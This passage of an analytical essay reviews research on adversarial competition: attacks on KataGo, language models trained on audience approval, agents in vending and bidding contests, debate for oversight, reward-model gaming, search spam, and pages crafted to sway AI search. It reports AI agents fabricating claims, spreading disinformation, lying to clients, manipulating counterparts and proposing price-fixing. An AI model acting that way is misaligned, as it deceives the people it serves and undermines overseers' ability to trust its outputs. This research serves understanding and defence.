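KataGo's developer has kept adding attacks to its training. In February 2024 he included positions from the gift attack and from a retrained cyclic attack, but Tseng and colleagues still found a way to beat the network released that May. KataGo 1.16.0, released in 2025, added a setting that makes the program search both passing and other moves properly when a pass would end the game. The setting is on by default in the modes for playing against KataGo or analysing games, and should make premature passes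 less likely when the program has enough visits.

The largest recent change to KataGo is support for transformer models, which first appeared in an official release with version 1.17.0 on 29 July 2026. Its developers describe these models as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones, and plan to use transformers in the main self-play training as well. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that the switch alone will solve the problem, although their transformer was much weaker than KataGo and they did not rule out that a deeper one would do better.

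### Moving victims, bystanders and partners

All these attacks targeted victims that had stopped learning. Many deployed systems fit this description, because operators often test a model and then freeze it. A victim that kept learning might adapt after a run of unusual losses, before the adversary had finished training. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind. But an adversary can also exploit the way a victim learns during the contest, as in the repeated games with no-regret learners.

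Most of the evidence also comes from contests between two players. With more parties, an attacker may not need to take part. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained "neutral" agents that influence the victims only through the shared environment. The neutral agents could not see the victims' rewards, so the researchers treated damage to the victims and delays to their tasks as signs of failure and rewarded the agents for both. They report that the victims' win rates fell by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving simulations. A victim that trains only against its direct rivals would have no experience of this kind of attack.

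Self-play gives even less protection when the players share a goal. Exploiting a partner's weakness then hurts both players, so copies learn to avoid each other's weaknesses and never expose them. Rewarding one partner for making the other fail doesn't help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that such an adversary sabotages the task. In their toy example, it picks an action that gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does, so the victim has nothing to learn. They instead allow the adversary only strategies that would be a best response to some possible partner. It can then expose a real weakness but can't simply refuse to cooperate.

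Go has an exact score that determines the winner. Even the pass attack, which looked like cheating by human standards, was a legitimate win under the rules. When a fallible judge decides the result, an opponent can also win by exploiting the judge, and we can't tell from these experiments how much harm that would do.

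## Experiments with competing language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually compete by writing sales pitches, bids or arguments. A person or another model then picks the winner, with no exact score like the one in Go. A competitor can try to win without supplying a good product or a true answer.

One way to do this is to lie, which would count as input spoofing on Manheim's list. A lie can work on any judge who can't check it. Another way is to exploit how a particular judge decides, for example by replying first if the judge tends to accept the first offer. This doesn't require a false statement, and giving the judge better access to the facts wouldn't necessarily stop it.

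### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. (8B means that each model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The training worked as follows:

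1. The model read an item and wrote two messages about it, reasoning privately before each.
2. GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, played 20 people with different biographies. Each read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other.

The table shows the results of a second method, "text feedback", which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 per cent. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product (in sales) or as disinformation (in the other tasks).

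| Model and task | Gain, percentage points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In Llama's posts it fell from about 80 to 57, although the posts also became more popular. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but that is only about four more pitches. GPT-4o checked the trained model's pitches three times, and the rate it found ranged from 0.98 to 1.46 per cent, a wider gap than the increase.

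The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that had demographic profiles instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose by 19 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by about 6 per cent.

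Some of the harm came from false claims. In one example, the untrained model advertised a smartwatch case without mentioning its material. After training with text feedback, it said the case was silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The simpler training method produced the vaguer phrase "high-quality materials", which is closer to exploiting the audience's taste for confident advertising. The simulated buyers chose between pitches without seeing the product description, so they had little chance of telling accurate details from invented ones. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications using outside knowledge. However, when they showed real people pairs of descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, people chose the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

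Rivalry played little part in this experiment. Both messages came from the same model, and no rival lost a customer or changed its strategy in response. A monopolist could follow the same procedure by testing two drafts of an advertisement on a focus group. The results are therefore evidence about optimizing for approval. Competition may push firms to optimize for approval more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

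### Rival vending businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by the company Andon Labs, usually four rival agents run vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. (An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as ordering stock.) Each is supposed to make as much profit as it can. The agents see one another's prices and stock, and can exchange private emails, money and goods. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or collusion.

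In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 leading models. They classed an email as "misaligned" if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Their main classifier, which combined a language model with checks against the simulator's records, labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails misaligned. Classifiers based on models from two other companies labelled 11.5 and 10.4 per cent misaligned.

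False factual claims made up about 65 per cent of the misaligned emails, but it's unclear how many were lies. The researchers had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 131 of the false claims, and the main classifier found no clear intention to deceive in any of them. But summaries can leave out intentions, and the researchers also found 69 innocent-looking emails whose senders had knowingly misrepresented something. Many of the errors were easy to avoid. For 73 per cent of the 137 false claims about payments, the sender had looked at its bank record within the previous simulated day.

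Most of the misaligned emails have little to do with exploiting a counterparty's proxy. A false claim about a payment could mislead anyone who trusted it, whatever they were trying to measure. Manipulation, such as creating artificial urgency, comes closer because it targets how the recipient makes decisions. But manipulation and threats together account for only about 14 per cent of the misaligned emails.

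Collusion made up the remaining 21 per cent or so. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 asked a rival to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The theoretical models in which competition repairs a measure require that rivals do not collude, but these agents sometimes proposed collusion without anyone suggesting it.

An agent was also more likely to send a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. When Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, the odds were still 1.42 times as high. They don't claim that one email caused the other. The reply may not be retaliation, since an agent that accepts a price-fixing offer is also sending a misaligned email.

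The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent every 30 days during the year, whereas we would expect them to rise if dishonest rivals steadily made one another behave worse. Agents may have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine. The bankruptcy of some badly behaved agents can't fully explain the decline, because individual agents also became less likely to send misaligned emails over time.

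Li and colleagues found no sign that stronger models exploited weaker ones. The difference in ability between sender and recipient was almost unrelated to whether an email was misaligned. But the estimates are imprecise. With labels from one of the other classifiers, the data are compatible with anything from a 60 per cent reduction in the odds of misalignment to a 60 per cent increase.

The paper also compares 12 models running a business alone with the same models facing competitors. The main comparison measures profit and days in business, not misaligned communication. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors. Sharing customers should lower profit anyway, so this difference doesn't show whether competition made the agents less honest.

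### Bidders who lie to a client

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which lies are much easier to identify. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile with its true costs, skills and limits. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with their profiles.

In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and at least $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so an honest bidder has to admit a serious weakness.

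The researchers tested six models with instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception. When each bidder made a single proposal, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of contests. Each agent then took part in a session, reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions. Afterwards, the models made at least one false claim in 90 to 98 per cent of contests, and their win rates had risen from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent.

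Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents evolve towards deception. However, lying was already close to its maximum before the agents learned anything, although the share of statements that contained a falsehood did rise. One round of learning also can't show where agents would settle in the long run. The client's instructions require it to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100 per cent, but the paper doesn't explain why neither bidder won more than 10 per cent in the single-proposal contests.

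The experiment is also a weak comparison of honest and deceptive strategies, because it mostly compares different styles of lying. Agents told to win without lying often did well, and in a test on ten scenarios, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest after this advice. But the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of these agents' turns. Two of the three models tested this way made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents given no advice about honesty.

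Here the lies do exploit a proxy. The client is instructed to check whether a bidder did "explicitly promise to meet the constraints", and a bidder loses nothing by promising. A real client could ask for references or a penalty clause, which would make an empty promise riskier.

In another version of the contest, the bidders spoke for several rounds and could challenge each other's statements. They still made false claims in 80 to 92 per cent of contests. The exposure game might lead us to expect more honesty, because an agent that exposed its rival stood to win the contract. However, neither bidder could see the other's profile, so it could accuse its rival but not prove anything to the client.

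### A market that rewards the first reply

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses such as restaurants. A customer's benefit is:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if an order includes everything the customer asked for, including features of the restaurant such as outdoor seating, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $10 on average, an order that fits leaves the customer $11 better off if it costs $9 and $8 better off if it costs $12. An $8 order from a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating leaves the customer $8 worse off.

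All the models the researchers tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Speed is therefore a proxy that restaurants could exploit without lying, since one with a poor offer could win by replying quickly. If every restaurant became faster, customers would still not get the best meal. The experiment shows that this opportunity exists, but the restaurants in it didn't learn to exploit it through repeated competition.

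Showing the customer's agent more restaurants also made its choices worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable restaurants, received poor offers early and accepted them.

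More choice can therefore hurt a customer whose agent chooses badly. Better search helped a great deal. When agents saw only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. These models date from 2025, so the size of the bias may well differ in newer ones.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In its usual form, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less chooses between them. Each model tries to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's errors. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent.

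*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains from debate when the debaters could use a passage hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak or no gains when the judge could see the relevant information. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from bringing evidence to the judge, which is easier than helping the judge reason about evidence it already has.

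Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The judge saw the full problem and the proposed solution, and the researchers knew the right answer.

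They report *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. This score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. For example, if 62.5 per cent of the answers are correct, a judge that approves them all scores 62.5 per cent on accuracy but only about 38 per cent on macro-F1.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
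|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, and the two small differences are not. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these cases, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic could give an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through it.

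In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less checking after they received the critic's response. They summarized its disagreement as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models.

Rivalry probably didn't produce the gains. The critic could agree with the proposer, and removing the rebuttals didn't measurably change the judge's performance. One independent opinion provided most of the benefit. The researchers also didn't train the models to win, so we can't tell whether a critic under strong pressure to persuade would still help a weak judge or learn to mislead it.

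*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It compares debate with a protocol in which expert models try to resolve their disagreement together. Weaker judges were more accurate with the collaborative protocol in 10 of 12 conditions. However, collaboration offers little protection if both experts want to mislead the judge, whereas debate gives one of them a reason to object.

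Results also differ between human and AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgments, but in most settings it brought no comparable gains for weaker models. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The rise was barely significant (p = .044), and the fall narrowly missed significance (p = .068). With more than 40 experiments, we would expect a couple of results this strong by chance.

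Even where debate works, it may work less well as the gap in ability between supervisor and system grows. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the system became stronger.

### Training the judge against the contestant

Developers can also use an opponent to find answers that the judge scores wrongly, then retrain the judge on them. They often train a language model, called the *policy*, with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. The policy learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model stays fixed, the policy can find answers that the reward model overrates, much as the Go adversaries found positions that a frozen KataGo misjudged.

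To counter this, developers can collect the policy's latest high-scoring answers, ask people to rate them, retrain the reward model on those ratings and then continue training the policy. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each correct fact and half a point for each reference. A policy could earn five extra points by inventing ten references. Raters who looked them up would mark the answer down, and the retrained reward model would stop rewarding references like them.

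If the raters were impressed by the references and never looked them up, retraining would reinforce the error. Retraining also needs ratings that keep up with the policy as it changes. Elasky and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive and that developers typically collect them separately from training, so the ratings may describe answers that the policy no longer writes. Ratings from other models are cheaper but easier for an opponent to exploit. Retraining may also fail to protect against new attacks, since the program retrained in the nine-round Go arms race resisted the attacks it had met but lost to a new one.

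*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its models more robust by training attackers and defenders together, although this is the company's own assessment.

### Judges, checks and accusations

The experiments differ in who decides the contest, whether that judge can check claims, and whether an agent gains by exposing a rival.

| Contest | Who or what decides | Can claims be checked? | Does exposing a rival pay? |
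|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches and posts (El and Zou) | Simulated audience | No | There is no separate rival |
| Vending businesses (Li and colleagues) | Profit in the simulation | Payments can, past transfers of goods mostly can't | Not directly |
| Bidding, several rounds (Ying and colleagues) | Simulated client | No | Yes, if the client believes it |
| Restaurants (Bansal and colleagues) | Customer's agent | Only by asking the restaurant | Not if the first offer wins |
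| Debate on code and puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | Weaker model | Partly, by working through the solution | Yes |

The bidding contest and the debate experiment both give an agent a reason to expose the other side's errors, but only in the debate can the judge test an accusation against the problem itself. This fits the models in which easy verification matters more than the number of rivals. An available check also has to be used. In the vending emails, agents made false claims about payments soon after reading their own bank records.

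The comparison is still loose, because the two experiments use different models and tasks. The bidders also had strong reasons to lie, while the critic in the debate was free to agree. A better test would start with El and Zou's sales task and change one thing at a time. Some sellers would train alone and others against a separate model that could point out their errors. In each case, some audiences would see the product description and others wouldn't. If rivalry itself has a corrective effect, adding the rival should reduce false claims, and reduce them more when the audience can see the description.

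## Web search: ranking contests and the record of spam

A search engine is meant to put the most useful pages first. It can't measure usefulness directly, so it ranks pages by signals such as the words they contain and the links that point to them. Authors can see the rankings, and a high rank brings visitors and money. *Search engine optimization* (SEO) is the practice of changing pages to make them rank higher. It can help readers, as when a clinic replaces a technical term with the words that patients type. But some SEO raises a page's ranking without helping anyone, and people call the worst of this spam. This contest has run for about thirty years and involved millions of authors and real money, unlike the short experiments with language models.

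### From words to links

Early web search engines relied heavily on matching words. A page that repeated "cheap flights" looked more relevant to that query than a page that mentioned it once, so authors repeated terms throughout their pages. This "keyword stuffing" made word counts a poor guide to relevance. Engines responded partly by limiting the reward for repetition. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), a study of authors who compete over several queries, notes that measures of document quality can lower a page's score when it repeats a term too often.

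A bigger change was to use evidence from other people's pages. In the late 1990s Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, developed PageRank, which treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that score highly themselves. One common version of the formula is:

PR(p) = 0.15 + 0.85 · Σ PR(q) / L(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to page p, and L(q) is the number of links on q, so each page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. On this scale the average page scores 1, as long as every page links to at least one other.

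Suppose 20 average pages, with five links each, all link to a useful guide. The guide scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 20 × 1/5 = 3.55. Now suppose a spammer creates a target page and ten supporting pages, which nobody else links to. Each supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all ten. If T is the target's score and S is the score of each supporting page:

T = 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × S

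S = 0.15 + 0.85 × T/10

The solution is T ≈ 5.14 and S ≈ 0.59. The target outranks the guide, although no independent author has recommended it. Without the supporting pages it would score 0.15, and with 100 of them it would score about 46.5. This works because the formula gives every page 0.15 even if nothing links to it, and spammers can collect that amount from as many pages as they create. People call such a set of pages a *link farm*.

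### Trust, penalties and mass production

Link farms broke the assumption that links are independent recommendations. In 2004, researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed TrustRank as a remedy. People check a small set of pages by hand, and only these pages start with a score, which then spreads through links. In the example, the target and its supporting pages would all score 0 because no trusted page links to them.

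This gives spammers a reason to go after the trusted pages. If a page with a trust score of 10 and 20 links includes one to the target, the target receives 0.85 × 10/20 = 0.425 directly. The farm then passes that score back and forth, raising the target's total to 0.425/(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 1.53. A spammer may have to pay a trusted site for such a link or buy the site, which costs much more than making new pages. This makes the new proxy harder, though still possible, to game.

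By about 2010, "content farms" were publishing huge numbers of cheap articles on popular search topics. Their pages had the right words and often belonged to established sites, so neither words nor links reliably identified them. Google's Panda update, in February 2011, began assessing the quality of whole sites. Its Penguin update, in April 2012, demoted sites for keyword stuffing and manufactured links. But a penalty for suspicious links gives authors a reason to create such links to a competitor's site, a tactic much like the false accusations in the exposure game. In 2016 Google changed Penguin so that it mostly discounted such links and no longer demoted the whole site.

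More recently, language models have made it possible to generate a fluent page about almost any product, so fluency and originality no longer show that somebody put effort into a page. In August 2022 Google began a series of "helpful content" updates intended to favour pages written for people. In 2024 it adopted policies against mass-produced pages and against "parasite" content, which a third party publishes on a reputable site to benefit from that site's ranking. Such changes can face legal as well as technical challenges. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google calls a European Commission investigation into its anti-spam efforts "misguided" and points out that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

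Each new signal became a target, as the corrosive hypothesis predicts. However, gaming seems to have become harder for much of this history, since links from trusted sites are harder to get than repeated words. Language models have probably reversed some of that progress. We can't tell from this history whether results improved overall, because it consists mostly of what Google chose to announce.

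### Ranking contests among students

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied authors' behaviour in a controlled contest among 52 students. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three of 31 queries, usually against four others. A program ranked the texts, and the students saw the ranking and one another's texts before revising their own. The contest ran for eight rounds, and good rankings improved the students' course grades.

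The students didn't know the ranking formula. It combined the match between text and query with signs of quality, such as a varied vocabulary, and it penalized texts that people had marked as keyword-stuffed. The lead changed often. The most successful student won 11 of a possible 24 times, and most students could not stay first for more than three rounds in a row.

Competitors mainly imitated the winner. Raifer and colleagues found that when a text lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, its measurements moved towards those of recent winners, whether they had started higher or lower.

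A simple model explains why. Suppose authors believe that some feature, such as the share of words taken from the query, has one best value, and that a text scores lower the further it is from that value. Three texts have shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the one with 0.6 wins. The best value must then lie between 0.2 and 0.9. Neither loser can gain by moving away from the winner, so each moves towards it, in small steps if changes take effort, while the winner has no reason to change.

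Keeping a ranking formula secret is weak protection when everyone can see who wins, because authors can exploit the formula by imitating winners. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict which losing text would win next when the previous winner lost its place. The program's only inputs were how each text had changed and how similar it was to the previous winner. It picked the right text about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for a random guess and 36 per cent for picking the author with the most past wins.

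Winning texts also tended to become more repetitive over the rounds, with more words from the query and a less varied vocabulary, although the program's designers regarded variety as a sign of quality. This looks like a mild case of gaming, but the analysis concerned the authors' strategies, so it doesn't show whether readers would have found the later texts less useful.

Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023), in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, warn that changes made to gain a higher ranking can make search results worse even when the individual documents are good. This could happen through imitation, since five good pages that all resemble the previous winner offer a reader little more than one. Vasilisky and colleagues propose estimates of relevance that account for authors' incentives.

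Real web authors may behave like the students. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) compares successive versions of highly ranked web pages and finds that some of the changes match those in the contests. But the study has no direct evidence that the pages' authors were competing for the queries studied, and pages can become similar for other reasons.

### Language models as authors

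Later researchers replaced the students with language models. *CSP* (2025) presents a simulator that can run such contests with many queries and rounds. *RLRF* (2025) uses feedback from the ranking program to train language models as competitors. It cites earlier results in which models with carefully chosen prompts consistently beat students at revising a document for a single round. A person who writes a few pages by hand may therefore struggle against someone with a language model.

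*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence that rankers based on language models are biased towards text written by language models. If so, authors can raise a page's ranking by having a model rewrite it, whether or not the rewriting helps readers.

*Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) reviews research on these contests. Most of it concerns "white-hat" changes. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) also studies only these changes, which it defines as ones that do not degrade a document's quality. Experiments with this restriction can show how authors respond to a ranking, but not how much damage unrestricted competition would do.

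### When ranking by relevance is not best

Most search methods rest on the *probability ranking principle*, under which the page most likely to be relevant should come first. This serves readers best when the collection of pages is fixed and some standard assumptions hold. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland prove in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017) that it may no longer be best when page authors respond to the ranking.

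A small example of their model has two authors and two topics. Topic A accounts for 70 per cent of searches and topic B for 30 per cent, and readers look only at the first result. A page on one topic gives a reader searching for that topic a benefit of 1. A page that covers both gives 0.9, because the reader has to find the relevant part. Authors earn whatever benefit their readers get.

Ranking by relevance always puts a dedicated page above a mixed one. An adjusted ranking could do the same except in searches about A, where it would put a mixed page above a page devoted to A 40 per cent of the time. The table shows an author's average payoff per search.

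| Author's page | Rival covers A only | Rival covers both |
|---|---|---|
| A only, ranked by relevance | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both, ranked by relevance | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| A only, adjusted ranking | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Both, adjusted ranking | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| B only, either ranking | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the engine ranks by relevance, both authors do best by writing only about A. Readers interested in B find nothing, and the average benefit per search is 0.7. With the adjusted ranking, the only equilibrium is for both authors to cover both topics, which raises the average benefit to 0.9. The engine then has no dedicated page to push down, so the exception doesn't harm readers.

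Differences in skill can cause a similar problem. Suppose the topics are equally popular, and one author can write a page worth 1 on A or 0.99 on B, while the other can write a page worth 0.98 on A and nothing useful on B. If the engine always ranks the better page first, the stronger author writes about A and the weaker one contributes nothing. The total benefit is then 1, compared with 1.97 if the authors had divided the topics. If the engine instead chose at random, with equal odds, between pages of nearly equal quality, the stronger author would expect only 0.5 from A and would switch to B.

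Ben Basat and colleagues prove that ranking by relevance can lose up to half of the achievable benefit when authors differ in skill. With two authors, a coin-toss rule guarantees at least 59 per cent of that benefit. The coin toss improves what authors choose to write about, whereas the school's lottery worked by making faked points less valuable.

The model assumes that authors gain only when readers do, which excludes spammers. The theorem therefore describes how honest authors can crowd into the same topic. A ranking that sometimes promotes less relevant pages might also promote spam, so an engine would still need to filter out spam first.

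Ranking by relevance does have an advantage in stability. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that under this ranking, authors who keep making changes that improve their own results eventually reach an equilibrium. But a stable outcome can be poor, as when both authors write about A. *Competitive Retrieval* finds that when authors compete over several queries at once, their best responses may not converge.

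### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, studied a type of search where authors have a strong financial incentive. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" from Google (through Startpage, a privacy service), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023, gathering 6.6 million results.

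Many product reviews contain *affiliate links*, which earn the site a commission when readers follow them or buy something. The site can profit from a high ranking even if it has not tested the products. Bevendorff and colleagues counted these links and measured features of the text, such as how varied its vocabulary was. They also classified the most common sites by hand.

For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches 200 million web pages using a simple, word-based formula.

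| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews | Spam among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| Whole collection | 2.35% | 7% | not classified |

The commercial engines returned more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, but they were also better at finding reviews, which were the target of the queries. As a rough adjustment, dividing the first column by the second gives 0.54 for Google, 0.71 for Bing and 0.46 for ChatNoir. By this measure, Google is only slightly worse than ChatNoir. ChatNoir also benefits because hardly anyone designs pages to rank well on it. If it became popular, spammers could probably exploit its simple formula easily.

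Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, and the correlation between position and the average number of links at that position was −0.99. But individual pages varied so much that their links were a poor guide to where they ranked. The study also can't show that optimization caused the high rankings. Affiliate links are an imperfect proxy for poor quality, because respected review sites use them too.

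Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study by Bevendorff and colleagues. Spam sites often disappeared from the results immediately after an update or within two weeks. The updates of August and September 2022 had the largest effect, removing several spam sites entirely, and those of February and April 2023 brought smaller reductions in heavy use of affiliate links. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues call the updates' effect "mostly short-lived" but don't give a precise duration. Google's three product-review updates in this period came about five months and then seven weeks apart, so the recovery took place over weeks or months.

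Even so, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. On Bing, the number of affiliate links at the 95th percentile of pages fell by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, though it remained fairly high. Vocabulary became less varied on all the engines, which may mean that the text was getting worse even as the engines removed the most obvious spam. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the engines are most likely in a constant struggle with spam, though they also say the engines seem to be losing.

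Some of the spam sites had probably been legitimate until spammers bought or hijacked them. We would expect this when search engines trust established sites, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the sites' old reputations had helped them rank.

The amount of spam that remains is also a poor measure of how much an engine prevents. Suppose spammers submit 1,000 pages in one year and an engine blocks 990, leaving 10. The next year they submit 10,000 and it blocks 9,970, leaving 30. Visible spam has tripled, although the engine's success rate has risen from 99 to 99.7 per cent. Visible spam could also fall because spammers moved to another platform, even if the ranking had not improved. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how many pages spammers tried to get into the results, and search companies reveal little about this.

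The results cover one kind of search over one year, so they can't show whether Google was better ten years earlier. The study also ended in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it could capture only the beginning of mass text production by language models.

### Competing for a place in AI-written answers

Some search engines now answer queries in prose. A conventional search finds relevant pages, then a language model reads them and writes an answer that cites some of them. Web authors have a reason to compete to be cited early in the answer.

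*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page's style and presentation improves its place among the citations. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents from six areas, including retail products, video games and news. Only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and area produced a statistically significant improvement when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

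The largest of the three gains was 0.36 places, for retail products. Moving an unaltered product page to the top of the list that the model read raised it 2.77 places. Conventional search ranking therefore still mattered far more than style, at least for these two small models from 2024.

An earlier study by Aggarwal and colleagues reported better results for similar techniques, but it mainly measured how many words of the answer were about a page, which does not necessarily mean the model preferred that page. Anyone who sold these techniques based on that measure would have been optimizing a bad proxy for a place in the answer.

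Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of authors using the same technique. In the areas where rewriting helped, the average gain per user fell steadily and approached zero when everyone used it. This is partly arithmetic, because if an answer cites ten pages, their positions always average 5.5, and one page can move up only if others move down. Beyond the arithmetic, the experiment shows that early users gained and that their gain shrank gradually as others copied them.

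The contest is roughly zero-sum for authors, who also spend effort on rewriting. Readers might still benefit if the rewriting makes pages clearer, or lose if it adds dubious claims, but we can't determine which happens from citation positions.

Outright manipulation can leave all page authors worse off. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, created web pages for fictitious products, some with text designed to make a language model favour them. Manipulating one camera's page made Bing's AI search 2.5 times as likely to recommend it as a comparable camera. Before manipulation, Bing recommended real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm nearly twice as often as an unknown camera. With a manipulated page, the unknown camera did slightly better than the real ones.

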